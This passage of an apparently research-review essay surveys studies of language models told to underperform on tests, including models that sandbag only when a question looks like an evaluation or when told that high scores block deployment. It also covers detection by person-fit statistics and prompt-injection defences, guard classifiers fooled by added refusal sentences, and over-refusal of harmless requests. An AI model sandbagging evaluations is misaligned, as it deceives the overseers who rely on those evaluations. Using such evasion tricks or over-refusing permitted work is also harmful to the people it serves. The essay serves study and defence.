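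The results under the instruction to underperform fit the prediction better, because the answers concentrated on a few letters. But the registered hypothesis also required a difficulty correlation near zero, and the observed correlations were −0.371 and −0.363.

The results for the two-step instruction count most against the prediction. That instruction requires the model to find the correct answer, so under the prediction it should have produced content-aware answers. A defender could reply that the model could still avoid using the content, because always choosing I gives a wrong answer about 90% of the time. But a model could avoid using the content under almost any instruction to answer a multiple-choice question wrongly, so the prediction's exception for instructions that make using it unavoidable would almost never apply. The defender would then also have to explain why the models did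 not choose a single letter under the other five instructions.

Cacioli had separately hypothesized a partial return to the shortcut, because two steps might be too demanding. The collapse was in that direction but far more than partial. But this hypothesis is about what a model can do, not which of several available strategies it prefers.

The prediction could also fit the results for the vague request if answering normally is the easiest behaviour for a model trained to give correct answers. But that wouldn't explain why a more explicit request to underperform moved so many answers to E or G. Without a measure of difficulty that is independent of the results, almost any pattern in the table could count as the easiest behaviour.

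### Why one letter?

Cacioli considers several explanations for the collapse under the two-step instruction but cannot tell from the study which is right. One is that a model may be unable to find an answer and reject it before producing its first and only letter. Other evidence makes this plausible for small models. In the pilot, Llama-3-8B could not reliably pick the least likely option either. *It's Not Easy Being Wrong* (2023) found that language models were unreliable at picking the incorrect option even when there were only two, so that rejecting one meant choosing the other. Farajidizaji and Raina's largest model, with 27 billion parameters, did not have this problem. A model may need a certain capacity to follow such an instruction, just as a network needs enough capacity to learn an alternative to the shortcut during training.

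Inability cannot be the whole explanation, because it doesn't determine what a model does instead. Farajidizaji and Raina's smallest models fell back on the correct answer, and Llama on the letter I. Cacioli suggests that this may be the model's default letter, since both Llama models also gave it every time when a control prompt contained only the answer format.

If this control's prompt is the same for every question, greedy decoding must produce the same letter each time, so the 200 identical answers amount to a single observation per model. Another control prompt, which asked for a random letter without a question, produced E every time, so the models had at least two default letters, depending on the wording. A prior for certain letters probably contributed to the collapse, but the control prompts do not show that I is a general default.

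Greedy decoding also exaggerates small preferences. If a model gives the letter I a probability of 20% and every other letter about 9% on each question, it will answer I every time. Random sampling would show how strong the preference is, but Cacioli used it only in the first two studies, neither of which included the two-step instruction.

Quantisation may also have made the collapse more severe. Cacioli stored each parameter with about five or six bits instead of the usual 16, so that the models would fit on one consumer graphics card. The lost precision could change which letter a model picks when several are nearly tied. Quantisation can't produce the collapse by itself, because the same compressed models spread their normal answers almost evenly, with an entropy of 0.97 or more. None of the three studies ran a model at full precision for comparison.

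The study also tested only one two-step instruction, in one wording, so its results can't show whether the collapse was caused by the number of steps, the mention of the correct answer or a particular phrase. A simple test would be to let the model write down the correct answer first, because each step would then be easy.

### The same model with three different entropies

All three studies instructed Llama-3-8B to underperform on the same 2,000 questions, with the same quantisation. Their results should have been nearly identical under greedy decoding, but the pilot's differed from those of the other two.

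| Study | Normal accuracy | Accuracy when told to underperform | Entropy when told to underperform | Share of E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 40.2% | 26.0% | 0.793 | 31.8% |
| Rotated options | 38.0% | 21.7% | 0.681 | 51.2% |
| Six instructions | 38.4% | 21.7% | 0.696 | 49.6% |

Cacioli notes that the second result is stronger than the first but does not explain why. A change in the prompt is a more likely cause than small numerical differences between runs, which can change a few close decisions but are unlikely to raise the share of E by 19 points. The pilot paper quotes its normal instruction and its instruction to underperform in full, but the later two papers do not. Normal accuracy also changed, which suggests that any change in the prompt was not limited to the sentence about underperforming. Phi's most common letter changed too, from J in the pilot to D in the second study, where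 Cacioli had predicted J again.

Entropy fell well below normal in all three studies, so the general finding holds. The exact letters and amounts are less reliable. For this model, the unexplained difference between studies was 0.11, two thirds of the 0.17 difference between the instructions to underperform and to imitate lower ability. Farajidizaji and Raina found that the wording of a request can have a very large effect on mid-sized models. Cacioli's third study used only one wording for each instruction, so it cannot separate the effect of an instruction's specificity from the effect of its wording.

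### Larger models told to do badly

Farajidizaji and Raina's test of the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 is still the best evidence that larger models avoid the correct answer question by question. When asked for a wrong option, the model almost never gave the correct one.

*White Box Control at UK AISI* (Bloom, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama-3.3-70B scored well below chance on simple multiple-choice tests when told to imitate a very weak model and answer without written reasoning. A real weak model would score at about chance, so the imitation was poor, but the low score is evidence that Llama was avoiding correct answers. The same prompt did not make it underperform consistently on tasks with written reasoning.

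A milder request can have almost no effect. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) told 21 models to answer exam questions as a student with a weak grasp of the subject. The table shows some of the accuracy scores, in per cent, with the normal prompt and then with the weak-student prompt.

| Model | Medical licensing | English reading | SAT reading and writing | SAT maths |
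|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.6 → 93.9 | 95.8 → 95.7 | 97.6 → 97.8 | 92.4 → 91.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.1 → 96.6 | 93.3 → 91.9 | 96.4 → 95.9 | 91.4 → 91.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 89.1 → 89.7 | 64.6 → 63.3 | 68.5 → 68.3 | 76.6 → 75.1 |
| Llama-2-13B | 77.5 → 72.0 | 45.9 → 42.8 | 46.9 → 47.7 | 26.7 → 26.4 |

Accuracy typically changed by less than one percentage point, and sometimes rose. The struggling-student prompt in Cacioli's pilot had a similarly small effect. Li and colleagues say the models' drive to be correct overrides the instruction, and that the models "cannot unsee" the right answers. Their experiment does not test that explanation. The prompt was deliberately vague about what a weak student would know, and it did not ask for wrong answers. GPT-5 might have underperformed if asked to make specific mistakes.

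Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026), in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, studied prompts that do specify the mistakes. Models played primary-school pupils for trainee and practising teachers, using a profile that listed what the pupil knew and which misconceptions to keep. To follow such a profile, a model has to use the content of each question and answer it wrongly in a particular way. Xu and colleagues found moments where a simulated pupil had shown too much knowledge, then gave the question from each moment to several models.

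GPT-5.3-chat, which had played the original pupils, broke the profile again in 61.7% of the subtraction cases when it saw only the teacher's question, and in 70% to 90% when it also had the earlier conversation. In a science task, the rates were 21.6% with the question alone and 33% to 47% with the conversation. These are not typical failure rates, because the team selected cases where the model had already failed once. More capable models generally did better. High reasoning effort made GPT-5.5 slightly better on single questions but slightly worse when it had the earlier conversation.

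A model may also have to decide when to answer badly. *Playing Dumb*, an undated forum post, describes a test of its method on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and one other model.

The instruction told the models to answer wrongly only if a question looked like part of a test of their abilities. Each of the 200 biology questions had a formal version and a casual one. Accuracy was at least 50% lower on the formal versions for all three models, while GPT-5.2 did as well on the casual ones as it did without the instruction. The questions were open-ended because the models responded to any list of options as if it were part of a test. The results show that large models can answer wrongly on request and only in the specified situation, but not that they worked out the correct answer first, since almost any careless reply to an open question will be wrong.

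Summerfield and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers told a model in its prompt that developers would not deploy it if it got more than half of its mathematics questions right, but did not directly order it to fail. The model scored lower than it did without this information, and its written reasoning mentioned the need to underperform. Summerfield and colleagues distinguish between what a model can do when told to and what it tends to do without instructions. The experiments with direct instructions measure only what a model can do when told to.

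The results for these larger models are accuracy scores and failure rates, not letter counts like Cacioli's. Letter counts would add little for the lowest scores, because a model that always chose the same letter could not score far below chance when the correct answers are evenly spread. They matter most for scores close to chance, which could come from always choosing one letter, answering at random, or mixing honest answers with avoidance of the correct one.

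### Looking for improbable patterns of mistakes

Response-position entropy would not reveal a model that avoids correct answers and spreads its choices evenly. Cacioli acknowledges that the measure may therefore work less well on more sophisticated models. Person-fit statistics are instead based on which questions a model gets wrong.

They rely on item response theory, a method from educational testing. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, applied it to the answers of up to 192 language models. In their version, the probability that a model with ability θ passes an item is

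P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates stronger models from weaker ones. An auditor can estimate a model's ability from all its answers, then calculate how probable its pattern of passes and failures is. A failure is surprising if the model had a 95% chance of passing the item, and many such failures produce a poor person-fit score. Unlike Cacioli's measure of difficulty, b comes from many models, so the auditor does not need a normal run of the suspected model.

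Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this on harmful requests, where refusing counts as the correct response. Their prompts told models to be as cautious as possible during an evaluation, so the models made themselves look safer instead of less knowledgeable. With the threshold set to falsely flag 10% of normal models, person-fit flagged 90% of the runs in which a model changed its behaviour only in its weakest category of harm, and 97% of the runs in which it changed only after a trigger phrase. It flagged just 35% of the runs in which a model became more cautious on every item, because the answers resembled those of an ordinary, more cautious model. Comparing the model's estimated ability with an earlier estimate caught 84% of these runs.

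The same rates may not apply to knowledge questions, but the reasoning does. A model that avoids the answers it knows will fail the easiest questions and pass some harder ones, which is improbable at any level of ability. A model that always answers "I" will also produce an unusual pattern, because its successes have little to do with difficulty. Person-fit statistics might flag both, so an auditor would still need to check whether the model chooses its usual letter when that letter is correct.

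## Studies of models trained to resist adversarial instructions

Developers also train models to recognise instructions they should not follow, such as harmful requests from users and commands planted in web pages that an assistant reads for its user (prompt injection). The models learn the rule for recognising these instructions during training, so the theories of simplicity bias apply directly, without Cacioli's extra step from training to the choice of a strategy within a prompt. The intended rule depends on who gave an instruction or what a request would lead to, but the training data often contain easier cues to the same answer, such as an instruction's place in the prompt or an alarming word.

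### System text and user text

In a chat model's prompt, the company that runs the service writes the system message, and the person using it writes the user message. Special markers separate the two, but the model receives them as one sequence of tokens. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether models trained to give the system message priority distinguish the two sources or only recognise phrases typical of attacks.

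Ordinary tests cannot answer this question, because the attacks appear only in user messages in both training and testing. The team therefore compared the effect of the same sentence in the user message and in the system message. The system message listed requests that a bot had to refuse, and the sentence told the bot to ignore those limits. An ordinary GPT-3.5 model refused 100% of the time when the sentence was in the user message and 74% when it was in the system message. After fine-tuning on data meant to teach the priority of system messages, the rates were 99.8% and 99.2%. There is no single correct response to a system message that contradicts itself, but the training had clearly made the model less sensitive to which message contained the sentence.

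For their main experiment, Wang and colleagues trained on harmless examples only and tested on attacks, so that the model could not rely on memorised attack phrases. The training set had about 2,300 examples built on 50 system instructions. In each example, the user's text could be mistaken for an instruction. One system message told the model to say whether a question called for a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical answer, and the user's text was "What if humans could live forever?" The correct output was "Hypothetical", not a reply to the user's question. In the test, the system message told the model to grant access only for the right password, and the user messages were attempts to obtain either access or the hidden instructions.

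The table shows the percentage of attacks that Llama-3-8B resisted. Gandalf and TensorTrust are online games that have produced large collections of such attacks.

| Test | Before training | Harmless examples | Swapped examples added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf Summarization | 10 | 90 | 94 |
| Gandalf Ignore | 0 | 86 | 94 |
| TensorTrust, revealing instructions | 4 | 33 | 96 |
| TensorTrust, granting access | 4 | 33 | 72 |

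The gains in the middle column came partly from a shortcut. When the team swapped the system and user texts in other harmless examples, the model's output hardly changed. It had learned to treat certain kinds of task, such as checking grammar, as instructions wherever they appeared. Adding swapped examples to the training data removed that correlation and produced the scores in the last column.

The retrained model relied on another shortcut, which was to treat text near the start of the prompt as an instruction. In one test, its accuracy fell from 100% to below 50% when general sentences such as "You are an AI assistant" came before the key instruction. The same sentences reduced accuracy much less when they came after the instruction. To separate distance from content, Wang and colleagues inserted blank tokens, and then changed only the numbers that encode each token's position. Both times,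 the model gradually stopped treating the system's text as an instruction as the text's distance from the start grew.

As in the stars and moons example, two cues fitted the training data equally well. Role markers and closeness to the start of the input both showed which text came from the system, and the model relied on closeness. Wang and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that pretraining made this cue more available, since every text has a beginning but few contain role markers.

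### A gap in the position numbers

Their remedy makes the boundary between the roles easier to detect. If the last system token has position k, the first user token normally has position k + 1. The team gave it position

k + 1 + d

With k = 8 and d = 256, the user's text starts at position 265. Within each message the numbers still rise by one, so the model can follow the word order. The software assigns these numbers, so a user cannot imitate the gap through the text they write.

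With the original harmless examples, the gap raised Llama's resistance to revealing its instructions in TensorTrust from 33% to 62%, but its resistance to granting access only from 33% to 37%. Gemma-2-9B's resistance rose from 70% to 92% for revealing instructions and from 37% to 50% for granting access. Fine-tuning the markers themselves changed no score by more than five points.

The swapped examples worked better than the gap against the task-type shortcut in Llama, much as counterexamples did for image classifiers. The gap was more useful against the start-of-prompt shortcut, where models trained with both handled extra opening sentences better than models trained with the swapped examples alone. Training on prompts with these sentences also helped, but Wang and colleagues object that this kind of patching never ends, because someone has to discover each shortcut first.

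Not all language models use closeness to the start as a cue. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open models harmless instructions that conflicted, such as two styles for naming a data field, and varied only how the instructions were delivered. Of the replies that followed one of the two instructions, 72% to 95% followed the first when both were in the same message, compared with 23% to 63% when they were in separate messages. When a system instruction came first and conflicted with a later message, every Qwen model followed the later message more often. Models also respond to writing style, which, according to *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026), influences the role they attribute to a text more than the role markers do.

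### Harmless text that defences reject

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, tested StruQ and SecAlign, which fine-tune a model to ignore instructions in the part of the prompt reserved for data. In the training data for such defences, the attack usually comes after the legitimate instruction, so a late position predicts an attack well. A defence that relies on cues like this will also reject harmless text.

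The team put two unrelated exam questions in one prompt. Mistral with SecAlign gave no usable answer to 1.1% of the first questions and 89.6% of the second ones. With StruQ, the figures were 2.4% and 62.2%. These rates include any output without a recognisable answer, not only explicit refusals. The undefended model is a poor comparison here because it apparently received its questions one at a time. A further test with five questions per prompt provides a better one. The undefended Mistral kept answering throughout, while the response rate of the StruQ version dropped sharply from the second question on.

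The paper's most quoted figure, a 90% rejection rate for Llama-3 with StruQ, is weaker evidence because, for Llama, the second question was in the data field, where the defence trains the model not to follow instructions.

Li and colleagues also studied words common in attacks, such as "override". They used 113 harmless prompts that each contained three such words, and then removed the words. The table gives the percentage of harmless prompts wrongly flagged by five external filters, which screen text before it reaches a model.

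| Filter | Ordinary prompts | Prompts with trigger words | Same prompts without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAIv2 | 13.8 | 53.9 | 23.8 |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1 | 58.5 | 47.7 |
| PromptGuard2 | 7.4 | 11.5 | 1.7 |
| FMOPS | 65.3 | 86.7 | 78.7 |
| Deepset | 65.9 | 87.6 | 86.7 |

The abstract claims that a single trigger word raises false refusals by up to 50%, but that figure comes from comparing the first two columns, which cover different prompts, and each prompt in the second column has three trigger words. Removing the trigger words is the better test. This lowered ProtectAIv2's rate by 30 of the 40 points separating the two columns, but LakeraGuard's by only 11 of 49, so something else about these prompts set off LakeraGuard. The fine-tuned models were less sensitive. Llama with SecAlign flagged none of the ordinary prompts and 15.9% of those with trigger words, and Mistral with SecAlign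 flagged almost none of either.

The evidence for the third bias, against unfamiliar topics, is weak. For example, Mistral with SecAlign's average accuracy on three academic benchmarks fell from 23.3% to 10.1%. Li and colleagues say each prompt in this test contained a single question, but for three of the four defended models the averages are within 0.1 percentage points of those from the two-question prompts, so the position effect may also explain this loss. They also did not compare these results with results on equally hard questions about familiar topics.

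### Refusal wording as a sign of safety

Many companies use a second model, called a safety classifier or guard, to check whether a response is harmful. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang et al., 2026) examined two datasets for training these classifiers. WildGuardMix has 21,286 responses to harmful prompts, including 10,651 refusals, all labeled "unharmful". In GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labeled "harmful". Developers often get their safe examples from models that refuse harmful requests and their harmful examples from models that don't, which would explain the pattern.

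Refusal wording is thus a nearly perfect predictor in the training data, but a response can contain a refusal and still be harmful. The team added a sentence of refusal to harmful responses, left the rest unchanged, and tested nine classifiers on them. The table shows the percentage of harmful responses that a classifier caught without an added sentence but missed with at least one of three refusal sentences. The control column shows the same measure for three sentences that are not refusals.

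| Classifier | Training data | Missed with refusal wording | Missed with control wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | WildGuardMix | 37.7 | 0.7 |
| GuardReasoner-1B | GR-Train | 21.7 | 5.0 |
| GuardReasoner-8B | GR-Train | 16.0 | 5.7 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | Aegis2 | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Nemotron Content Safety 4B | Aegis2, with reasoning | 4.9 | 3.6 |

The last two classifiers were hardly more sensitive to refusals than to other sentences. Their training dataset, Aegis2, includes 5,200 added safe responses that vary more, for instance by explaining a danger or offering other help. These responses probably weakened the link between stock refusals and safety, but the classifiers differ in other ways too, and nobody has trained the same classifier on both kinds of data.

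WildGuard also classifies whether a response is a refusal. In 38% of the cases where the added sentence changed its harm label, its refusal label stayed the same, so misclassifying the whole response as a refusal does not fully explain the error. Feng and colleagues also switched off a small share of the attention heads and neurons in seven classifiers, which cut the average miss rate from 16.4% to 3.4% but changed the classifiers' ability to recognise real refusals by about two points at most.

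### Alarming words in harmless requests

The opposite error is over-refusal, in which a model refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. For example, "How can I kill a Python process?" is about closing a program. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Over-Refusal via Dynamic Semantic Routing Calibration*, trace such refusals to safety training data in which verbs like "kill" occur mostly in harmful requests. When they replaced some of Qwen2.5-7B's general training examples with harmless requests that look harmful, the model's score for answering such requests rose from 0.34 to 0.76. The new examples and the test both came from OR-Bench, so the result shows that the cue can be weakened, but not that the model learned to judge intent in general.

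*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) removes the openly harmful words from harmful training examples and finds that the harmless wording left over can also become a trigger for refusal. In the model's internal representations, the harmless requests it rejected were closer to this leftover wording than the harmless requests it accepted.

The responses in the training data matter as well as the requests. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) split each refusal into a stock sentence, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and an explanation. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on different combinations of these parts, using the same 256 harmful requests and 1,024 ordinary instructions each time. The table shows the percentage of requests that the model answered.

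| Refusals in the training data | Harmless look-alikes | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Stock sentence, then explanation | 39 | 2 |
| Stock sentence only | 48 | 2 |
| Explanation, then stock sentence | 60 | 4 |
| Explanation only | 71 | 6 |
| Explanation only, naming the request | 80 | 5 |

Kim and Kim conclude that stock sentences encourage reliance on superficial cues. The same sentence fits every harmful request, so the model can learn to produce it in response to any feature these requests share. To explain what is wrong with a particular request, the model has to use the request's content. A language model writes from left to right, so if the stock sentence comes first, the model has refused before it explains anything. That may be why adding an explanation after the stock sentence did not help. However, the improved model also answered a few more of the harmful requests.

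### Training the cues out of reasoning models

In *DeShortcut-Align*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tried to stop models that reason at length before answering from relying on two such cues: alarming words and the chat template (the standard formatting around a message).

They first followed a 7-billion-parameter model through ordinary safety training by reinforcement learning. In the first 40 steps, its reward rose quickly and its safe behaviour became more dependent on the template. From then until about step 100, this dependence shrank, but the model refused more and more harmless requests. After that, the reward was close to its maximum and the training signal nearly vanished.

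Liu and colleagues compare the last phase to gradient starvation. The method they used, GRPO, samples several answers to each prompt and weights each answer by

(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

If all the answers earn the same reward, every answer's weight is zero. The training signal can therefore vanish once a shortcut earns the maximum reward, whereas with logistic loss it only weakens. The signal also vanishes when a model has learned the intended rule, so its absence doesn't show which rule the model learned.

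DeShortcut-Align has a remedy for each cue. For word cues, the team measured which words in a harmful request most affected the refusal, had GPT-4o write harmless requests containing those words, and rewarded the model for answering them helpfully. For formatting cues, they trained the model to give the same safe response when it could not attend to the template. The table gives percentages for the untrained model, standard GRPO and GRPO with both remedies, in that order.

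| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests handled safely |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | 1.7 → 74.3 → 31.0 | 46.4 → 99.9 → 97.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 14B | 3.0 → 42.3 → 20.3 | 60.9 → 99.5 → 95.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.3 → 34.0 → 18.7 | 70.8 → 99.6 → 98.3 |

Over-refusal fell by roughly half but stayed well above its level before safety training. On FalseReject, one of the three tests included in the averages, the models still refused 41% to 47% of harmless requests.

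Each remedy worked only on its own cue. With the remedy for words alone, the 7B model refused just 28.7% of harmless requests, but its safety score varied by 12.9 points depending on the template, compared with 6.5 after standard training. With the remedy for formatting alone, that variation fell to 2.6 points, but the model refused 70% of harmless requests. Suppressing one shortcut evidently made the model rely more on the other. Liu and colleagues argue that good results against other kinds of attack rule out further shortcuts, but the remaining refusals of harmless requests suggest otherwise.

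Identifying the right words also mattered less than the method's design implies. In a version with supervised training, adding harmless requests built around randomly chosen words cut over-refusal from 48.7% to 35.3%, and using the identified words cut it to 28.0%. So about two thirds of the improvement came from adding harmless requests, whichever words they used. However, the random words lowered the safety score more, to 80.2%, compared with 85.9% for the identified words.

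### A training set designed against shortcuts

OpenAI built a training set with such shortcuts in mind, which Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) describe in *IH-Challenge*. IH stands for instruction hierarchy, an order of priority among the sources of instructions: system, developer, user, and then tools such as a search engine. The intended rule has an exact definition. Let B be the set of responses that the higher-ranking instructions allow, and C the set that the next source's instructions allow. The new allowed set is

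B ∩ C if the two overlap, and B if they do not

Suppose the system message requires an answer in JSON, a data format. If the user asks for French, the model can follow both instructions and should write the JSON in French. If the user asks for plain text instead, no response can satisfy both instructions, so the model should ignore the user's request.

The tasks are deliberately easy, such as including a certain word, keeping a PIN secret or copying the last city name from a message in a fixed format. If a model fails, it is probably because of the conflicting instructions rather than the difficulty of the task. Some tasks combine up to six requirements. During training, another model writes the conflicting lower-priority message, tests it on the current version of the model being trained and then revises the message.

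A short Python program grades each response. Guo and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because the trained model could learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, as the small model in the train puzzles exploited a weak verifier.

A model could still pass the PIN tasks by refusing every request that mentions a PIN. This works less well on tasks with other formats, because a refusal in ordinary prose is not valid JSON. One family of tasks targets the shortcut directly by counting a refusal as a failure. For example, a user might ask for a made-up PIN for testing, in words that make the request look forbidden.

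After reinforcement learning on these tasks, GPT-5-Mini's average robustness over 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Robustness here means obeying the higher-ranking instruction when a lower one conflicts with it. This measure alone does not show whether a model refuses too much. Without the family of tasks that discourages over-refusal, robustness was even higher, at 95.7%, but the score for answering permitted requests fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and helpfulness on sensitive topics fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

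### Tests unlike the training tasks

Some of the 16 tests are drawn from the same distribution as the training tasks. The table below lists tests drawn from other distributions. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for a protected instruction in the system message and the second is for one in the developer message.

| Test | Before, % | After, % |
|---|---|---|
| Tutor keeps an answer secret | 96 / 97 | 99 / 99 |
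| Gandalf Password | 99 / 98 | 99 / 100 |
| TensorTrust | 86 / 76 | 94 / 91 |
| System IFEval | 92 | 96 |
| RealGuardrails, distractors | 88 | 95 |
| RealGuardrails, handwritten | 82 | 89 |
| Conversations, system against user | 84 | 95 |
| Conversations, developer against user | 83 | 95 |
| Conversations, system against developer | 86 | 86 |

The average over these twelve scores rose from about 89% to 95%, a smaller gain than the ten points over all 16 tests. Several scores had almost no room to improve. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that Gandalf and TensorTrust contain tasks similar to the training tasks. Part of the training set was also based on IFEval's formatting rules.

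The conversations are better evidence that the model learned something general, because people wrote them to attack earlier OpenAI models and no simple program can grade them. Failures fell by more than two thirds when the user was the lower-ranking source. They did not fall in conflicts between system and developer messages, although the intended rule treats every pair of ranks alike. The model may have learned to distrust users more than it learned to compare ranks. Grading errors could also explain the difference. A language model graded many of these tests, and both examples of grading error in the paper involve a system message and a developer message.

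Two further results suggest that the model learned the intended rule. When the system message contained a safety policy, unsafe responses fell from 6.6% to 0.7% while helpfulness stayed about the same, even though training had included no graded judgements about harm. In a version of TensorTrust where the higher-ranking instruction allows the user's request, the model complied 90% of the time, compared with 91% before training, so it was not simply refusing whenever a password came up. But its score on the equivalent test from the training distribution rose from 79% to 100%, so the reduction in over-refusal did not carry over to TensorTrust.

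None of these tests swaps the texts of two roles, as Wang and colleagues did to expose the task-type shortcut. Laddha and colleagues came closer with gpt-oss, a pair of open models that OpenAI had trained to follow the same order of roles. When these models acted on one of two conflicting instructions, they usually followed the developer's instruction over the one in a later message. In tasks with tools and files, however, they were less likely to follow an instruction over a conflicting one if the same wording appeared in the developer message instead of a user message. The same was true of all the other models in the study.
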